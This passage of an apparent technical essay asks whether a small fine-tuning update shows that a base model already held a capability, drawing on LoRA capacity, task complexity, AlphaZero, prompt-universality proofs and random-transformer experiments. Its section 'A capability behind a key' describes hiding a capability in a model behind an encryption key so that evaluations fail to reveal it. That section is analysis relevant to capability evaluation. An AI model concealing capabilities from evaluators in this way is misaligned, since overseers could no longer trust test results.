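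Ordinary SFT continues to train on tokens to which the model already assigns a probability above one half. When Xu and colleagues concentrated training on the tokens below that threshold, a rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B recalled 96% of phone-book entries, up from 47%. The adapter had the same number of parameters both times, so the lower recall was not due to its size.

What an update stores also depends on the type of training. Tan and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, a common form of RL that compares several answers to the same question. In one task, the model had to find a detail in a staff record in its prompt, but the answers to some training questions were random eight-digit numbers that were not in the prompt. With SFT, the adapter stored 4.5 of a number's 26.4 bits if the number's question appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. With GRPO, the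 same adapter stored nothing, because the model never produced any of the numbers and so was never rewarded for one.

The adapter had 2.2 million trained parameters, which was more than enough capacity in both cases. RL with a right-or-wrong reward could not add content that the model had almost no chance of guessing, but it can store answers that the model often produces by itself. On three-digit addition, which the base model already got right 77% of the time, SFT and RL both reached about 94%. Tan and colleagues estimate that SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and that GRPO, the RL method, stored about 57. This difference may partly explain why Morris and colleagues found that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL does to reach the same score.

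### Where LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning

Random numbers are an extreme case, and people usually fine-tune a model to make it better at something. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. They trained Llama-2-7B, which had only been pretrained, on either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions with answers. They tested coding with HumanEval, in which the model writes short Python programs.

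| Training data | Test | Best score, LoRA at rank 256 | Best score, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text (20 billion tokens) | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, raw text (up to 20 billion tokens) | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code, questions and answers (73 million tokens) | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers (103 million tokens) | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

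On raw text, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank tested, and the gap widened with more data. After 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 adapter performed only about as well as full fine-tuning did after four billion. When the training data was questions and answers, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning or came close, but lower ranks did worse on code, scoring 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the data. LoRA preserved more of the base model's other abilities. After training on the code questions, the rank-64 model averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 41.4% for the fully fine-tuned model.

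Thinking Machines reached a more favourable verdict on LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on an instruction-following dataset (Tulu3) and a reasoning dataset (OpenThoughts3), at ranks from 1 to 512, and chose the best learning rate for each. They measured loss instead of test scores. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. After that point their loss kept falling, but more slowly with further examples.

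The two sets of results largely agree once the amount of data is compared with the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines estimate the information in a dataset by adding up the model's loss, in bits, on each token the first time it appears in training. (Donoway and colleagues' excess description length starts from a similar sum.) The total is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise the dataset, and is usually about one bit per token. Twenty billion tokens of raw text therefore hold up to about 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 640 million trained parameters, so at two bits each it can store about 1.3 billion bits, roughly a fifteenth of the total for the raw text. The question-and-answer datasets hold at most about 73 million and 103 million bits, which fit easily.

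This explains all four rows of the table, but not every result. A rank-64 adapter could store about 320 million bits, four times what the code questions contain, yet it scored eight points below full fine-tuning on code. On mathematics, the same rank reached 62.4%, close to the full result. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because English mathematics problems are closer to the pretraining data than code is. The two-bit figure may also be too high here, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach it, whereas these adapters were trained on only a few passes through the data. Thinking Machines found another problem, unrelated to capacity. Using a large batch of examples at each training step hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

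The estimate can also be wrong in the other direction, because a model does not have to memorise a dataset to learn from it. Llama-2-7B improved steadily during full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of code, although the whole model could store only about 14 billion bits at two bits per weight. The part of the data that improves a HumanEval score could be far smaller than the dataset, and neither set of experiments measured its size.

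## Does a short description show that the knowledge was already in the base model?

Whether a small update shows that the knowledge was already in the base model depends on how many bits school mathematics needs, and nobody knows that number. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the number of bits a task needs with and without a base model, and measure how small that number can be with one.

### Task complexity

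They define the complexity of a task T as the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches a chosen score δ:

C(T) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The program has to contain everything it uses, apart from the question it is answering. The conditional complexity C(T|θ) has the same definition, except that the program can also read the weights θ of a given model. The difference between the two is the information that the model holds about the task at that score:

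I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ)

For example, if the shortest program for a task has a million bits, and the shortest one that can use the model has 5,000, then the model holds 995,000 bits of information about the task. This amount can't be negative, because a program can ignore the weights. It also can't be much larger than the shortest description of the weights, because a program without the model could include that description and then run as if it had the model.

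In this notation, someone who argues from a small update starts from a small C(T|θ), assumes that C(T) is large, and concludes that I is large. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis in the same terms, as the claim that a short program is enough for many useful tasks with a high C(T) once a pretrained model is available. They found no principled cutoff for a short program, so they plot the best score they found at each length.

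Program length also depends on the programming language. The definition of complexity here uses Python and doesn't count the length of its libraries. Switching to another language changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be larger than a program of a few thousand bits. The definition also leaves out the work of finding the program and the time needed to run it.

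### Three ways to build a short program

Since any working program sets an upper limit on C(T|θ), Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs from training data, from adapters and from prompts.

A data program contains compressed training examples. It decompresses them, fine-tunes the base model on them, and then uses the fine-tuned model to answer questions. The base model compresses the examples, using about log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which it assigns probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. For mathematics, the researchers used between eight and 32,768 examples from MetaMathQA, as well as the full set.

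An adapter program contains trained LoRA weights at 16 bits each. In a variant called Bayesian-LoRA, training also sets the rank and numerical precision of each adapter matrix, which saves bits. A prompt program leaves the weights unchanged and contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. Every program's length includes its Python script, which takes 2,080 to 8,376 bits depending on the method.

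### Results on school mathematics

The three base models were SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo3, all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. With an empty prompt, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs did not do substantially better.

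The shortest programs mostly used a prompt. If the 4,358-bit program did too, its script took 3,704 bits and its prompt about 650. In that case, the base model solved 72.2% of the problems with its weights unchanged, which would be direct evidence of its competence.

To see what pretraining contributed, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the same methods and data on Olmo3-7B with random weights. The best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% when they started from the pretrained weights. Pretraining must therefore have supplied something that these methods could not.

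The pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits, and SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes), the size of all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each. A much shorter program would probably be enough, because it could repeat the fine-tuning from the 30-million-bit dataset.

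Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement for either SmolLM3 or Olmo3-7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that post-training makes what the model learned in pretraining easier to reach. But they also report that both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training data, which could explain part of the effect. They estimate that SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of data, which is more than enough to teach new skills as well as bring out old ones. A short program for the post-trained model therefore doesn't show which stage of training supplied the skill.

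The search for short programs can easily miss good ones. Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning needs more than superficial knowledge, because training only a model's output layer did not produce good scores on tasks such as GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs for Olmo3-7B that were shorter and better than those this method produced. They also tried combining compressed data with a few trained parameters, but this did not improve on their results. They could not tell whether those results were close to the best possible or the combination was a poor method.

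### The missing measurement

All these results are upper limits on C(T|θ). A small C(T|θ) implies a large I only if C(T) is large. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that they could not estimate C(T), because that would require finding the shortest program that works without a pretrained model. They chose tasks for which a high C(T) is plausible.

The 1.1% score from random weights doesn't show that C(T) is high, even though a random network holds no information about mathematics. A program that scores 67.6% without access to any other model certainly exists, because it could store all the weights of the best fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, which would take about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. Training from random weights didn't find that program, so it could also have missed a much shorter one.

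C(T) for school mathematics at that score is therefore at most about 112 billion bits, but nobody has proved a useful lower limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general obstacle to proving one, a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any formal system of proof, there is a length L such that the system can't prove that any particular string needs a program longer than L to print it. The paper adds that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Printing a string is a special case of a task, so the same obstacle applies to task complexity. Nearly all long random strings need long programs, but that doesn't prove that any particular one does.

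C(T) also depends on whether the task is a test set or the whole range of problems it represents. A program could score close to 100% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions by turning each question into an index and looking up the answer in a table. At about 12 bits per problem for the index and the answer, the table would take only about 16,000 bits. If the task were just those problems, C(T) would be low and no model could hold much information about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this by defining the task over a probability distribution of problems and building their programs from training data. The claim that C(T) is large therefore has to be about unseen problems.

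### Perfect chess in a few thousand bits

A task can be extremely hard in practice and still have a short program. For example, a simple procedure called minimax search plays perfect chess. If the game is over, the value of the position is the result. Otherwise, the program tries every legal move, evaluates each resulting position in the same way, and chooses the best one for the player to move. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that minimax is a short program. A perfect player can therefore be written in a few thousand bits, about as many as the program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K.

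A short program can play perfect chess by exhaustive search, but nobody can run it to the end. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. A computer that checked a billion positions per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to check each one once. But C(T) depends only on the program's length, so perfect chess is a simple task by this measure.

Because I is at most C(T), no model can hold more than a few thousand bits of information about perfect chess, whether it is a world champion program or a network never trained on chess. By this definition, even a strong chess network contains almost no information about chess, so the definition leaves out an important quantity, the computation that the network saves.

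### AlphaZero

Minimax search is impractical, but another short program can produce strong chess in a feasible amount of time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess without human games or advice. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The network's weights start random, so AlphaZero plays at random at first.

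AlphaZero then plays against itself. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet explored much. The simulations yield better move probabilities than the network's own. When the game ends, the rules score it as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network to match the improved move probabilities and to predict the result, and AlphaZero uses the updated network in the next games.

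Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to play these games and another 64 to train the network. After four hours, or about 20,000 chip-hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. It examined only about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so the network's weights made up for much of the difference in search.

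AlphaZero's network contains tens of millions of weights, which take more than 160 million bits to store at 16 bits each. But anyone with the rules of chess, the training code and the random seed could, in principle, repeat the training and obtain the same weights. As Finzi and colleagues point out, the rules and the code are both short, so the trained network also has a short description.

The inference from a small update also applies to AlphaZero, although it was not a fine-tune of a language model. The base model is the random network, and the update is the difference between the trained and random weights, which has a short description. The random network contained no knowledge of how to play chess, so a short description of the update does not show that the capability was already in the base model.

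The argument mistakenly uses different time limits for different steps. It seems to work only when the program that produces the update can run for hours but the one that produces the capability can run for only minutes. If both can run for 20,000 chip-hours, the update has a short description, but so does strong chess, so step 2 fails. If both can run for only a few minutes, AlphaZero's training code can't finish, so strong chess may need a long program. But the update then needs a long program too, because that program has to contain the trained weights or something nearly as long, so step 1 fails.

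### Measures that include running time

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which he explains in *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012). An object's logical depth is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces it. If that program is the object's most plausible explanation, its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. The definition also considers slightly longer programs, because they may be much faster. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow because their shortest program contains the flips and prints them. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep because every known short program for them takes a very long time to run.

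Depth separates the length of a description from the work needed to carry it out. Another approach is to combine them into a single number. The computer scientist Leonid Levin did this with a measure that *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), a survey of the field, defines for a string x as

Kt(x) = min { len(P) + ⌈log₂ t⌉ }

where the minimum is over programs P that print x within t steps. The logarithm makes sense if one imagines searching blindly for the program. One extra bit doubles the number of candidate programs, and doubling the running time doubles the time each candidate needs, so the two cost the same. Unlike the shortest program length, Levin's measure is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) notes.

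A version of Levin's measure for tasks would hardly change the result for chess, because a search of 10⁴⁷ steps adds only 156 bits to a program of a few thousand bits. The logarithmic penalty on running time is a reasonable way to measure how hard a program is to find by blind search, but it is far too small to exclude programs that nobody could run.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), Achille and Soatto relate information to time more directly, for tasks in which the solver can check its own answers, such as proving a theorem. The solver could eventually find a proof by trying every possible one, so it doesn't strictly need any information from training data, but the data can make the search faster. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data shares with the solution. With ten shared bits, the search can be about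 1,000 times faster, and with 100, about 10³⁰ times faster.

The simplest remedy is a fixed time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes the standard version, which sets a limit in advance and considers only programs that finish within it. Applying this limit to both C(T) and C(T|θ) prevents the mistake in the AlphaZero argument. The amount of information a model holds about a task then depends on the limit, so anyone who reports that amount also needs to report the limit.

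Finzi and colleagues take a similar approach to data. Among programs that run within a given time limit, they look for the one that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data encoded with its help. They call the length of that program the data's epiplexity. It measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can find, while the length of the encoded data measures what still looks random to that observer.

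Their experiments with cellular automata show that a very short rule can generate a lot of structure. These automata are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the row, and there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and their estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules take eight bits, but only rule 54 gave the models a lot of structure to learn.

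In another experiment, the models predicted rule 54 over 64 steps. Some predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row first. At small compute budgets, direct prediction worked better, and the models learned more structure as the budget grew, probably including how moving patterns behave and collide. Above a certain budget, writing out intermediate rows suddenly worked better, and the amount of information in the best model dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

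So even for a fixed task, the number of bits required for a good solution can depend on the available computation. They consider such a sharp drop unusual and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data. Their figures are also estimates from training neural networks, so shorter programs may exist. They define a version of epiplexity that takes an existing model as given, which is closer to what the inference requires, but they leave applying it to pretrained language models to future work.

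Running time also matters when I is used to judge whether releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose. They write that if I is low, release does not make the task easier. The chess example gives reason to doubt this. A trained chess network holds at most a few thousand bits of information about perfect play, but releasing it would make strong play far easier for anyone who lacked the computation to train one. A low I is therefore reassuring only if the measure counts running time.

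### Does the objection apply to language?

Chess has short rules, but nobody knows a short program for answering questions in ordinary English. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the example "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" A program needs the information that apples and oranges are fruits, and it can't work out what English speakers mean by "apple" from first principles. It also can't try every answer until one works, as a theorem prover can, because the question doesn't come with a way to check the answer.

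Suppose, for illustration, that school mathematics problems use 5,000 words, and that a program has to pick out each word's meaning from 1,000 possibilities. That takes about ten bits per word, or 50,000 bits in total. Relationships between real words would lower this total, but grammar and multiple meanings would raise it. Even a tenth of it is far more than the 208 bits of the 13-number update, so for such a small update, step 2 requires only a few thousand bits of English that have no shorter description, rather than a C(T) in the billions.

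A short program might still exist in principle. Finzi and colleagues consider whether a program could simulate the basic laws of physics until the natural world emerged, and natural data with it. They conclude that probably no observer that could physically exist could run the simulation, so natural data is complex for all practical purposes. C(T) for school mathematics is therefore probably much larger than 208 bits under any realistic time limit.

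This makes it reasonable to conclude that the base model holds a lot of information useful for the task. But I is a single total, so we cannot tell from it what the information is about. The arithmetic in a school problem is a short sequence of basic operations that a small program can carry out. Much of the information could be about English words and everyday facts, and much less about the ability to plan a solution.

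The comparison with AlphaZero is also limited because most of a language model's training computation usually comes before fine-tuning. AlphaZero's training code was short, but it ran for thousands of chip-hours, starting from a random network that took almost no computation to make. Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token, so for a given model the amount of computation depends on the number of tokens. At roughly 250 tokens per question and answer, MetaMathQA has about 100 million tokens. SmolLM3's first stage of pretraining used eight trillion, so one pass through MetaMathQA takes about one eighty-thousandth as much computation.

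A fine-tune of that size can't have rediscovered everything that took all of pretraining to compute. If the time limit is long enough for the fine-tune but far too short for pretraining, C(T|θ) is small and C(T) is probably large, so we can again infer that I is large. However, the base model's contribution may then include the results of long computations as well as information from its training data. Both count as information under the short limit, because a program that had to rebuild either from scratch would run out of time.

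This reply is weaker for long runs of reinforcement learning. Such runs can generate their own training examples and check the answers, much as AlphaZero did, so they can use more and more computation while the code and the problem set stay short. A time limit on the fine-tune alone also leaves out the computation a model does after training, which can be large if, for example, the model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.

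## Can a small change make a network run a much larger computation?

The length of an update limits how many different models it can produce, but not how much computation each model does. In a program, changing a loop's limit from 10 to 10 billion takes a few characters and makes the loop run a billion times longer. A small change can also make a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, run for much longer, because a transformer can keep generating output and using it as input for as long as it is allowed to run. So a small update might add a capability that takes a lot of computation, even if the base model holds little information about the task.

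### A transformer that runs programs

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, each a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. An instruction can move one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain value, or halt. Prompts, inputs and outputs together use only 23 different tokens.

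As the transformer runs the program, it writes down each instruction it carries out. Its attention layers can reconstruct both tapes from this record, for instance by adding up the left and right moves to find the current position.

The prompt's length depends on the program, not on how long the program runs. Qiu and colleagues convert a two-tape Turing machine (a standard theoretical model of a computer) with K working states into 27K + 1 instructions. A jump takes one plus or minus sign for every instruction it passes, so the prompt for a ten-state machine can be thousands of tokens long. The prompt's description length is much smaller, about 345 bits, because the machine's rule table has only 40 entries, one for each combination of a state and two cell values, and each entry specifies one of 396 possible actions. The number of tokens the transformer writes is roughly proportional to the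 number of steps the machine runs.

If the prompt contained a minimax search program, which takes a few thousand bits, this transformer would play perfect chess given unlimited time. Before it received the prompt, though, it contained no more chess than a new laptop does. The transformer contributes only the ability to follow instructions, and a short program can do that too. If a short prompt makes it perform a task, the task must therefore have a short program, so step 2 of the argument fails. Step 3 still holds, because the prompt has to carry all the information specific to the task. The construction does disprove the idea that a small change can only bring out a computation that the network already performs.

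Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer's weights by hand instead of training it, and their proof assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention. Language models can also follow written instructions, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model could run a long program without mistakes.

### Prompts as lookup tables

Other proofs concern soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input. Training can set them to any values, so they need not match real words as the vectors of an ordinary prompt do. A prefix adds such vectors at every layer. Neither changes the weights, but the trained vectors count towards description length just as a weight update does.

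*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Such proofs usually rely on specially chosen weights, but *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) uses one attention layer with random weights. It proves that for almost any such layer, and any function in a broad class of continuous functions, some soft prompt makes the layer approximate the function.

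The soft prompt works by averaging. Suppose someone knows a function's values y₁ to yₙ at n sample points x₁ to xₙ. A standard estimate of its value at a new point x is a weighted average of the known values, in which yᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Nearby points therefore count most, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai choose each vector in the prompt so that the layer gives yᵢ the right weight. Finding each vector requires solving a few linear equations, which almost always have a solution when the network's weights are random.

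The prompt is in effect a table of the function's values, and the network only averages them. For functions with a limited slope, the average squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the length of the prompt and d is the number of dimensions in which the input varies. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes a prompt 1,000 times longer if d is 1, and a trillion times longer if d is 10.

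The number of trained vectors may not show how much information they hold. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) design a transformer in which a single trained vector can produce any sequence of N tokens. The vector stores one token of the sequence in each coordinate, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and N of ten, it holds about 150 bits. They also varied one vector in LLaMA-7B, a trained model with a vocabulary of that size, and found 46,812 different ten-token outputs. This demonstrates control over about 15.5 bits, although their search was not exhaustive.

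Ordinary text prompts are more limited, because each token must come from a fixed list. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for any transformer, some long answers can't be produced by any much shorter text prompt, because there are more possible answers than prompts.

Trained weights bring further restrictions. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix cannot change how an attention head divides its attention among the parts of a given input. If position i originally gave position j a share Aᵢⱼ of its attention, then with a prefix it gives

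Aᵢⱼ(1 − aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the share that now goes to the prefix. Every share shrinks by the same factor, so a word that received twice as much attention as another still does. In one experiment, they took a small transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning did not. They add that the number of trained parameters was not the only obstacle, since fine-tuning the same number of weights can be enough to learn a new task.

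This restriction doesn't affect Hsu and Lai's proof because their input is a single vector, so there is no attention pattern within the input to change. The restriction matters for longer inputs such as sentences.

The obstacle can appear even in very simple tasks. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports experiments on small networks that had learned to predict flips of coins with random biases. A soft prompt could make these networks optimal predictors for one particular coin, but not for a mixture of two coins. Some methods that train the weights could make them optimal for the mixture.

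Even when a suitable prefix exists, training may not find it. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that the proof for a single attention head constructs a prefix but does not show that a model could learn one.

### More steps before the answer

In practice, a small update is more likely to produce a large computation through chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it writes something. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that transformers without chain of thought can't compute parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones of any length contains an even number of ones. With chain of thought the task is easy, because the model can read the string one digit at a time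 and write down whether the count of ones so far is odd or even.

Merrill and Sabharwal give a more general result. For any function that a Turing machine computes in t steps, some transformer can compute it with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to t. These results show that suitable weights exist, but they do not guarantee that training will find them.

An update that makes a model write out its steps may need very few bits. Suppose the base model normally answers a multiplication problem immediately, but would work through it correctly if its reply began with "Step 1". The update then only has to make that opening more likely.

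For example, take a model that gets 99.9% of single-digit steps right, such as multiplying seven by eight and adding a carried three, but never chains them together. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers by hand takes 49 single-digit products and roughly as many additions, or about 100 steps. If the model tries to write the answer at once, it will almost always be wrong. If an update makes it write out the steps, and its errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are right is

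0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The score rises from about 0% to 90%, although the model is no better at any single step.

Whether the base model already had this skill depends on the token limit and the prompt. With a limit of 20 tokens per problem, neither the base model nor the fine-tuned one has the skill, because the working doesn't fit. With a limit of several thousand tokens, the base model was already competent if adding "show your working" to the prompt is enough to get it to 90%. In that case, the update only changed what the model does when nobody asks for the working.

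But the base model might fail with every prompt, perhaps because it loses track of the columns. In that case it can do the single-digit steps but lacks the method for combining them. An experimenter could check this with a short script that prompts the model for one step at a time and keeps track of the results. If the model and the script together reach 90%, the model can do the steps and the script supplies the method. Such a script would take only a few thousand bits, so an update of that size could teach long multiplication to a model that had never learned it. We therefore can't tell from an update's small size whether it taught the method or only got the model to use one it already had.

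The score on the long task might also improve because the model does each step more accurately. At 99% accuracy per step, the model would get only 37% of the 100-step problems right. Raising that accuracy to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but more than 50 points on long multiplication. This calculation is optimistic, since a model may do worse on a step partway through a long problem than on the same step alone.

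If the model can use a calculator, it doesn't need to know the single-digit steps. An update could teach it to send the problem to the calculator in the right format and copy the result. The model and calculator together would then be excellent at multiplication, even though the base model couldn't multiply or do the single-digit steps. Step 4 of the argument attributes everything missing from the update to the base model, which is valid only if nothing else contributes. Any measurement of the base model's contribution therefore has to account for calculators, search engines and programs that check answers.

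### Networks with random weights

Some experiments start from untrained networks. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) gave two-layer transformers random weights and froze the layers. They trained only the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens and positions at the input, and the output vectors that turn the last layer's result into a prediction.

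The four tasks were addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, finding the value that follows a given marker in a list, and checking whether brackets balance. With layers 1,024 numbers wide, the median score over ten random starts was 100% on every task. With layers 16 numbers wide, the median was 1.3% on modular addition and 26.6% on ten-digit addition, although fully trained networks of that width reached 97.2% and 67.5%.

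Freezing the position vectors as well did not lower the score on the bracket task. That task has only four tokens, so training adjusted four input vectors and four output vectors, or 8,192 numbers, while about 25 million weights in the layers stayed random. One might conclude from these parameter counts that the random layers already had more than 99.9% of what is needed to check brackets.

The result seems much less surprising when the update is measured in bits. At 16 bits each, its 8,192 numbers take up about 131,000 bits. A program for the same task only has to keep a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and check that the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. That takes fewer than 1,000 bits of Python. The update could therefore hold the whole program more than 100 times over, so its size is no reason to think that the random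 weights held any information about brackets.

The same conversion applies to other methods that don't train a network's main weight matrices. One method trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. Another trains only the numbers that rescale and shift values in the normalisation layers. A third trains no weights and instead searches for a mask that deletes some of them. The table gives the size of each update for the same two-layer network, assuming 16 bits per trained number and one bit per weight for the mask.

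| What changes | Numbers trained | Relative to the layers' weights | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output vectors for four tokens | 8,192 | 0.03% | 131,000 |
| Normalisation scales and shifts | 10,240 | 0.04% | 164,000 |
| Biases | 18,432 | 0.07% | 295,000 |
| Mask over all the weights | 0 | 0% | 25 million |

A parameter count can be misleading, most clearly when the update is a mask that selects which of a network's weights to keep. Zhong and Andreas cite earlier studies that found, inside random networks, smaller networks about as accurate as fully trained ones, without training any weights. The mask records a choice for each of 25 million weights, and even one that keeps only a tenth of them takes about 12 million bits to specify. A parameter count leaves out this information. It gives the update a size of zero, which would wrongly imply that the random network already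 had the whole capability.

So these experiments show that an update can add a large capability even if it has few parameters, but not that it can do so with few bits. To show that, a random network would have to learn a task from an update much shorter than any practical program for the task.

Zhong and Andreas instead conclude from their results that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before training and need only a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. But in this sense a wide random network has an enormous number of capabilities, including many that nobody will ever look for, so "present" no longer distinguishes what a network can do from what someone could make it do. Their explanation of how the trained vectors work is more informative. They say the vectors confine the computation to a few directions in which the random layers happen to do something useful.

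If this explanation is right, random layers should struggle with computations that need many directions at once. To test this, the researchers trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate other small transformers. Random transformers 512 numbers wide could imitate only much narrower ones, and their error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

Random layers were also poor at storing facts and modelling language. On a list of random associations, a random network with trained embeddings stored 0.41 bits per trained number, while a fully trained network of the same width stored 2.88. On simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trained numbers reached a loss of 2.64. A fully trained network matched that with about 0.7 million, and the best fully trained networks reached 1.35. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical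 but made little sense.

Trained embeddings can therefore replace pretraining on tasks with short, simple rules, but not on ordinary language. Consistent with this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a score of only 1.1% on school mathematics when they started from random weights.

### A capability behind a key

A very short update can still be practically impossible to find. A developer could train a network to solve mathematics problems, encrypt its weights with a 128-bit key, and store the encrypted weights inside a second model. The second model would be poor at mathematics without the key, but could decrypt and run the hidden network with it. The update that unlocks the capability would be just the key, which is shorter than the 208-bit update of Morris and colleagues.

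Here the argument from a small update reaches a true conclusion about stored information. The task may need millions of bits, the key supplies only 128, and the rest are in the base model. But the information in the base model is of little use to someone without the key. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

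Gradient training would not help find the key. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit decrypts the weights into noise, just as a completely wrong key does. No wrong key is measurably better than another, so training has no gradual improvement to follow. Anyone who wanted the capability would do better to train a new network from scratch.

Whether the base model "has" the capability again depends on the definition. Its weights hold the information, but they contain no usable parts without the key, and nobody could realistically find a prompt that would make the model competent. The description length is the same whether someone has the key or would have to search for it.

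Finding a short prompt can be hard even without encryption. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some prompt of limited length brings a transformer's loss on a task below a chosen level is NP-complete, even if the task consists of a single question and answer. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a transformer and a task, so that a suitable prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

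This result covers the worst case. It doesn't show that good prompts are hard to find for typical trained models, where people often find useful ones by trial and error. It is also weaker than what encryption requires, since a cipher is secure only if nearly every key is hard to find.

The 13-number update can't have been locked away like this, because ordinary training found it. Some intermediate changes must already have improved the model's answers often enough for the reward to guide the search. The success of training therefore gives evidence about the base model that the update's size of 208 bits doesn't, since an encryption key can be just as short.

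Failing to find a small update that brings out a capability is weaker evidence than finding one. A model with a locked capability and a model without it would fail the same tests, and fine-tuning would reveal the difference only if it happened to find the update that unlocks the capability. An evaluator can report how much they searched without success, but not that no small update would work.

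## How small an update is enough to improve reasoning?

In the best-known case of a tiny update improving a model's reasoning, the update consisted of only 13 numbers. The size of the improvement is uncertain because published scores for the model before fine-tuning differ by about 15 percentage points.

### The 13-number experiment

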